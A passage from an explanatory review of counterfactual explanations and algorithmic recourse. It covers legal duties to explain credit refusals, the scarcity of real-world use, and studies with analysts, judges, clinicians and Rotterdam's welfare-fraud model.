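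| US Regulation B | Misses it by omitting utilisation, but exceeds it on how much must change | Satisfies it and exceeds it | Satisfies it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Gives one element and nothing on the system's role | Gives the main elements but not the system's role | Names the main elements but not the system's role |

The closest counterfactual, which most methods try to find, does worst because each rule concerns what the decision was based on, and the closest change may involve only one feature. The middle letter does best, and the lender could complete it with a sentence on how it uses the model. With dozens of features, though, a list of every single-feature change would no longer be concise, and some features might have no change that works on its own.

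A legal duty also covers every refused person, including those for whom a method finds no counterfactual or for whom no allowed change would work. Cheon and colleagues propose reviewing such cases instead of sending a list of reasons, but a US lender that refused the applicant again after review would still owe them the principal reasons. An unconstrained counterfactual could help explain the decision, as long as the lender didn't present it as advice.

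### Whether the lender must honour the advice

None of these rules requires a lender to approve an applicant who makes the stated change and reapplies. The GDPR lets the applicant contest the original decision, Regulation B requires the lender to give reasons for it, and Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to an explanation of it. Even when a US lender refuses the requested loan but offers a different one, Regulation B does not require it to keep that counteroffer open for 90 days or any other period, according to the CFPB.

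The standard wording of a counterfactual, such as "Your loan would have been approved had your utilisation been 25%", describes a past decision. It remains true even if the lender retrains its model and then refuses the applicant at 25%. De Toni and colleagues showed how easily advice can expire before anyone has had time to follow it, and the law leaves that risk with the applicant. A lender that wrote "we will approve you if you reach 25% by June" might be bound by ordinary contract or consumer law, depending on the terms, but it would have to choose to make that promise.

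## Where counterfactual explanations have been used outside the laboratory

Lenders apparently seldom send refused applicants counterfactuals, with or without a promise attached. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) write in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* that recourse for refused bank loans, the field's most common example, does not seem to exist outside the literature. They also know of no public dataset that records real recourse. The closest real practice they name is the reason codes that US lenders send. Code 24, for instance, reads "too many bankcards with high balance compared to credit limit", but does not specify how many cards are too many or how far the balances would have to fall.

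That observation is nearly three years old, and little seems to have changed. One search of preprints since June 2024 for field or production studies returned five papers. All five appear to have recruited their participants, and none appears to be a randomised field trial. The closest match was *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, in which 41 participants judged invented loan applications in video interviews. A single search is weak evidence that no trial exists, but it gives no reason to doubt Bell and colleagues.

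The missing data limit what researchers can conclude. Bell and colleagues used a simulation to test whether recourse takes longer for people who start from a worse position. In it, 1,000 applicants competed for 100 places at each of 20 steps, with 100 newcomers each time, and one group had lower starting scores. The researchers had no record of how hard refused people try, so they had to assume it. When both groups made the same effort, successful members of the disadvantaged group needed 1.2 more steps to get a place than those in the other group. The gap grew to 2.3 steps when the disadvantaged group made half as much effort, but that group was 0.4 steps faster when it made twice as much. The direction of the gap therefore depends on how hard refused people try, which researchers can learn only from real applicants.

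De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* that people face decisions like a loan refusal only a handful of times in their lives, so their past behaviour doesn't show which changes a particular person finds hard. Their method, PEAR, asks the person to choose between a few plans and updates its estimate of how hard each change is for her after each answer. It found plans that took up to 50% less effort than those from methods that ignore preferences. Researchers can measure this reduction only for simulated people, because they need to know how hard each change truly is for each person. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that recourse research still lacks evaluation with real users.

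### Score simulators

Credit bureaus and credit-monitoring services offer score simulators, in which a consumer enters a change, such as paying off a card, and sees an estimate of the new score. The user picks the changed input x′ and the tool returns f(x′), whereas a counterfactual method starts from the desired decision and searches for x′. If the lender in the loan example offered a simulator, the applicant could enter a card utilisation of 40% and see a score of −0.6, then try 30% and see −0.2, and reach 0 at 25%.

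People using a credit score simulator would probably try only changes they could imagine making, so the results take account of their circumstances without their having to describe them. But they have to think of the right change themselves. Consumer simulators estimate a general credit score, while a lender may also consider income and the size of the loan, so a better score doesn't guarantee approval.

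Simulators therefore limit the observation by Bell and colleagues but don't refute it. People can explore how changes might affect a score, but a refused applicant still doesn't learn which change would have been enough for that lender. The companies that run simulators see the same person's credit file month after month, data that researchers lack. They could check whether people who try a change in a simulator later make it, and what else in the file changes when they do.

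### Software and prototypes

Anyone can download a counterfactual library such as DiCE, Alibi or CARLA, but their availability does not show that people use these methods in practice. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a tool that lets users add their knowledge of a subject as constraints on the explanation. Its developers stress that they constructed its credit examples and that these do not represent real conditions. They call for user studies and real case studies.

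Other papers use the language of practice more loosely. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) describes a test of how people receive counterfactual explanations "in practice" in smart homes. The researchers recruited 17 participants through personal contacts, and each judged six scenes. In one scene, none of the relevant conditions could be changed, so the counterfactual differed from the ordinary causal explanation only in wording.

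Several prototypes come from medicine. Liedeker and Cimiano (2023) built one to find out which explanations medical experts find most useful. Their system, described in *A Prototype of an Interactive Clinical Decision Support System with Counterfactual Explanations*, supports diagnosis with a Bayesian network, a model that represents how probabilities depend on one another and that people can inspect directly.

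*Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* presents RIAS, which predicts how patients will fare after a heart attack and uses DiCE to suggest changes that would improve the predicted outcome. The doctor first selects features she can influence, such as a drug, and sets limits on the dose. The developers write that this makes the suggestions always feasible. The limits make the suggestions actionable, but a suggestion could still be unsuitable for a particular patient.

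Some claims of practical usefulness rest only on computed scores. *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways from Wearables*, which concerns high blood sugar, reports perfect validity and an average of two changed features. From these and two other computed scores, it concludes that the explanations are "clinically meaningful and actionable in real-world settings". None of these scores measures a patient's blood sugar. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* is more careful and cites a 2025 review that lists clinical validation of counterfactuals as an open problem.

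### Tests with professionals

#### Retail analysts

Analysts at Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer, forecast store sales with simple models. The company was interested in more complex models, but these were hard to explain, especially when a forecast was badly wrong. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2019) presents a method for explaining such errors. For each of the five inputs that mattered most to a forecast, the method varies the value at random and finds a range that would have led to a reasonable prediction. In one example, a store had 9,628 contract hours, while the range for a reasonable prediction was 4,140 to 6,565. These ranges are a form of counterfactual explanation, used here by professionals checking a model.

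The model was trained on the company's records of 563 stores. Of the 75 participants, about 41 worked for the company, including data scientists and senior executives, and the rest came from the University of Amsterdam. The 44 who saw explanations answered three questions. On each of the two that involved judging whether a forecast would have a large error, 84% were right. On the other, 75% correctly named a change to the inputs that would have avoided the error.

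People who saw explanations agreed more strongly than the 31 who saw none that they understood why the model made large errors. They did not trust the model more, think better of its output or support its use more. Among those who saw explanations, the company's staff were less favourable to the model than the university participants on all three questions. This is a reasonable result for a method meant to expose errors, though it would disappoint a manager who hoped explanations would increase support for the model.

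The comparison group did not answer the three factual questions, because preliminary participants found them confusing without an explanation. The 84% can therefore only be compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The explanations also separate bad forecasts from good ones less well than the participants' scores suggest. All five inputs lay outside their reasonable ranges in 48% of forecasts with large errors and in 24% of the others. Large errors made up about 4% of forecasts, so in 1,000 forecasts, all five inputs would be out of range for about 19 of the 40 bad ones and about 230 of the 960 good ones. If an analyst used the ranges as a warning, more than nine in ten warnings would be false. Lucic and colleagues intended the explanations only for errors that had already been found.

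#### Judges

Courts in several US states use a scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The tool converts nine facts about the defendant (age, the current charge and seven measures of past contact with the justice system) into risk scores from 1 to 6, and a local table converts those scores into a recommendation. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested counterfactuals with eight sitting judges who already used the tool and had an average of 16 years on the bench.

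Each judge read invented cases based on records from a county in Iowa, thought aloud and made a decision. The judge then saw each single change to the nine facts that would have altered the recommendation, in either direction, and could revise the decision. The judges averaged 4.4 cases each, or about 35 in total. The counterfactuals did not change their decisions.

At first, the judges took the changes for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, saying their job was to decide about the person in front of them. Explicit coaching on how to use the information made no difference. Yacoby and colleagues had hoped that judges would treat the changes as evidence about the tool. For example, if removing one old conviction would change the recommendation from "detain" to "release", a judge might ask what that conviction was for.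 The researchers suspect that legal training explains the result, because judges are used to asking what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not if the defendant had been someone with a different record.

The order of events may also have contributed. Each judge had just announced a decision and defended it aloud, which makes a change of mind less likely whatever comes next. With eight judges and no comparison group, the study can't separate the two possible causes. It does show that people who regularly use a model can misread a counterfactual about it, even after a tutorial and comprehension questions.

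The tool is also a poor candidate for recourse, because defendants can't change their age, charge or past before the hearing. A counterfactual might still help a defence lawyer spot a conviction recorded wrongly in the file.

#### Clinicians

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared importance scores for individual measurements, counterfactuals and rules in a study of 39 nurses and physicians at two US health systems. The model being explained estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. It resembles eCARTv5, a model that hospitals have used in practice. Each participant saw five synthetic cases, each with all three kinds of explanation. Participants ranked the five features they thought indicated the patient's high risk, could revise the ranking after each explanation,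 and rated their trust and understanding.

All three kinds of explanation had positive effects, and importance scores had the strongest on every measure. Nearly half of the participants preferred to see several kinds together. The ranking task may account for part of importance scores' advantage, because the importance explanations listed five to seven features with a number for each, close to the answer participants had to give, whereas the counterfactuals showed only three to five. An expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so the model was never clearly wrong. Higher trust was appropriate in these cases, but the study can't show whether an explanation would have helped participants notice a bad prediction.

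One of the counterfactuals shows a danger specific to treatment. It states that the patient would have dropped below the high-risk threshold with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less oxygen in the air delivered to them. Doctors give more oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe, so the model has learned to associate a high oxygen setting with danger. Turning the oxygen down would lower the predicted risk but could harm the patient. Experienced clinicians would be unlikely to make that mistake, but limiting the search to things a doctor can control, as RIAS does, would not exclude the suggestion. The same reasoning applies to drug doses.

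Researchers have also worked on counterfactuals for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Federated Learning to Improve Counterfactual Explanations for Sepsis Treatment Prediction* (Düsing and Cimiano, 2023) uses a technique that lets several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. Düsing, Cimiano and colleagues, including hospital doctors, returned to the subject in *Integrating federated learning for improved counterfactual explanations in clinical decision support systems* (2024).

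Several of the same researchers took part in a pilot of a system that recommends antibiotics for sepsis, which Düvel, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*. They interviewed 19 intensive care physicians, each of whom assessed the same five past cases. The physicians agreed with the system's first recommendation in 56 of 90 recorded judgements, and with its recommendation after laboratory results in 41. For one patient, only one of the 19 physicians accepted the later recommendation. Düvel and colleagues acknowledge that the model was not yet accurate enough, and the physicians knew it was a pilot.

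The pilot tested recommendations, and the published interview questions don't mention counterfactuals, so it provides no evidence about how physicians would use them. It does show how much a counterfactual's usefulness depends on the underlying model. If a physician thinks the recommended drug is wrong, knowing what change in a blood value would have led the model to a different drug doesn't help her treat the patient.

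### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The best-documented model used in routine decisions provided no explanations. The city of Rotterdam used it to choose which recipients of long-term social assistance to re-examine for possible fraud, and in 2019 it triggered 22% of the city's fraud investigations. Officially it never left the pilot stage, and the city stopped using it in 2021. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the system in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* from public documents, mainly the training data, code and model file that journalists at Lighthouse Reports had obtained and published.

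The model combined many decision trees and used 315 features. Buszydlik and colleagues ran a published counterfactual algorithm on it and got explanations that changed up to 70 features. No welfare recipient could use a list of 70 changes. The researchers tried only one algorithm, and a method that limits the number of changes might do better. The benchmarks provide little evidence that it would, because their datasets rarely have anything like 315 features about each person.

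They then identified five ways in which the system could go wrong, and asked whether the best imaginable explanation would prevent each one.

| What could go wrong | Could an explanation help? |
|---|---|
| Biased or irrelevant data go into the model | Hardly; choosing suitable data is an administrative and legal task |
| Staff can't interpret the model's output, and recipients can't object to it | Yes, in part |
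| Recipients don't know that a model selected them | No; the city has to tell them first |
| Recipients are reluctant to complain or don't know how | Yes, in part |
| The model selects the same innocent people again | No; the city has to change the model or the procedure |

The third problem did occur, since the city did not tell recipients when the model had led to their investigation, and so they had no reason to ask for an explanation. The last problem may have occurred too, since the city investigated some people several times while the model was in use. Someone whose features stay the same will keep getting a similar score, even after an investigation has cleared them.

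Buszydlik and colleagues see some promise in recourse for complaints. Missed appointments were among the five features that mattered most to the model, and recipients could be expected to attend appointments. The most important feature, however, was age, which nobody can change. Advice to attend appointments would also let someone claiming money dishonestly lower their score while still committing fraud. Honest recipients have nothing to correct and need a way to contest the suspicion.

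In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors in three stages to design an interface for understanding and challenging the decisions of a welfare-fraud detection system. Counsellors see many cases and know the rules, so they may be able to use an explanation that a worried client could not use alone.

### What stands in the way

The organisers of a workshop on recourse at ICML 2021, a machine learning conference, wrote that the methods were increasingly common in the literature but "difficult to operationalize in practice". The cases above suggest several reasons for this difficulty, some of which have little to do with the algorithms.

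Someone has to send an explanation, answer questions about it and correct the record if it exposes a mistake. In Rotterdam, it was unclear who would have done this. The consultancy Accenture and a city research team developed the model, the research team later maintained it, and three teams in the welfare department used its results. According to Buszydlik and colleagues, the city's audit office found in 2021 that nobody had clear responsibility for the whole system. *Elucidating a ‘black-box’ transcends explaining the algorithm*, which draws on interviews with sixteen people in two Dutch national public bodies, also treats the algorithm as only one part of what an agency has to explain.

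Professionals have their own reasons for reluctance. The intensive care physicians in the sepsis pilot cared most about time, and were willing to use a system that reached a clear recommendation faster than they could. They also worried about the extra work of justifying decisions that went against its advice. An explanation would take time to read, and a record that a physician had seen it could matter if the treatment went wrong. One physician expected that, within a few years, following one of the system's recommendations would count as malpractice.

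Explanations can also help outsiders copy a model or make cosmetic changes to their records. The risk is greatest in fraud detection, because fraudsters benefit most from knowing exactly what lowers the score.

Privacy is an obstacle when several organisations hold the data. A bank might know an applicant's balance while another company knows her payment history, and neither is allowed to share its records with the other. *Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations for Federated AI* (Berning, Dunning and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes counterfactuals in such cases. Privacy is also at risk with methods that return a real approved person as the counterfactual, because a lender using one would be sending one customer's details to another. The lender would have to alter or combine the records first, and the resulting profile could then no longer be guaranteed to belong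 to a real person.

### Unused or unpublished

The table sets out the cases in which professionals took part or a model influenced real decisions.

| Case | Who saw explanations | Cases | Was the model in use? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts (Lucic and colleagues) | 44 of 75 participants, about half of them company staff | 3 questions each | No | Correct answers, trust, support for using the model |
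| Pretrial release (Yacoby and colleagues) | 8 judges | About 35, invented | Yes, without counterfactuals | Changes to decisions, spoken reasoning |
| Hospital deterioration (Brown and colleagues) | 39 nurses and physicians | 5 each, synthetic | A similar one | Trust, understanding, ranking of features |
| Sepsis antibiotics (Düvel and colleagues) | None tested; 19 physicians saw recommendations | 5 each, from past patients | No | Agreement, views on the system |
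| Welfare fraud (Buszydlik and colleagues) | Nobody | 22% of fraud investigations in 2019 | Yes, until 2021 | Hazards, and counterfactuals computed afterwards |

No counterfactual in these cases reached a decision subject or a professional making a real decision. The table includes only published cases, and organisations have few reasons to publish. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of European cities about fraud detection, and only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. By the end of 2024, the Dutch government's algorithm register listed 80 algorithms that public bodies used in social welfare, 28 of them for detecting fraud. The register doesn't show whether officials ever look at counterfactuals when they use these algorithms.

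Research on explanation tools in production doesn't fill the gap. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026) reviews 219 papers on explanations in machine learning operations, the work of building, releasing and maintaining models. Most of the papers concern models after release, when developers monitor them and users rely on them for decisions, but the review describes the use of explanations as fragmented and their reliability as insufficiently validated. It covers peer-reviewed articles from a Google Scholar search, so it can't show how many companies run such tools.

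The lack of public reports is fairly strong evidence that lenders rarely put counterfactuals in refusal letters. If a large lender had sent specific counterfactuals to thousands of refused applicants, consumer groups, journalists or the recipients themselves would probably have drawn attention to it. The lack of reports is very weak evidence about testing inside companies, which could be common, because an engineer who uses DiCE to find out why a model refuses certain customers leaves no public trace. The evidence about answers to individual GDPR requests falls somewhere between the two, since companies may have begun sending counterfactuals to one person at a time since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment without anyone collecting them.

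A lender could measure the effect of counterfactuals on real outcomes with a randomised trial. It would send every refused applicant the usual reasons and add a counterfactual to half of the letters, chosen at random. Suppose 10% of refused applicants normally come back and get a loan within a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%, the lender would need about 3,800 people in each group. The lender in the earlier cost example, which refuses 10,000 people a day, would have enough people after one day.

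Because the counterfactuals are assigned at random, the lender can compare everyone in the two groups, including those who gave up. It should count second refusals as well as approvals, since the main harm of getting this wrong falls on people who spend months following advice that no longer works. It would also have to follow the loans until borrowers had time to default, to tell real improvement from cosmetic changes.
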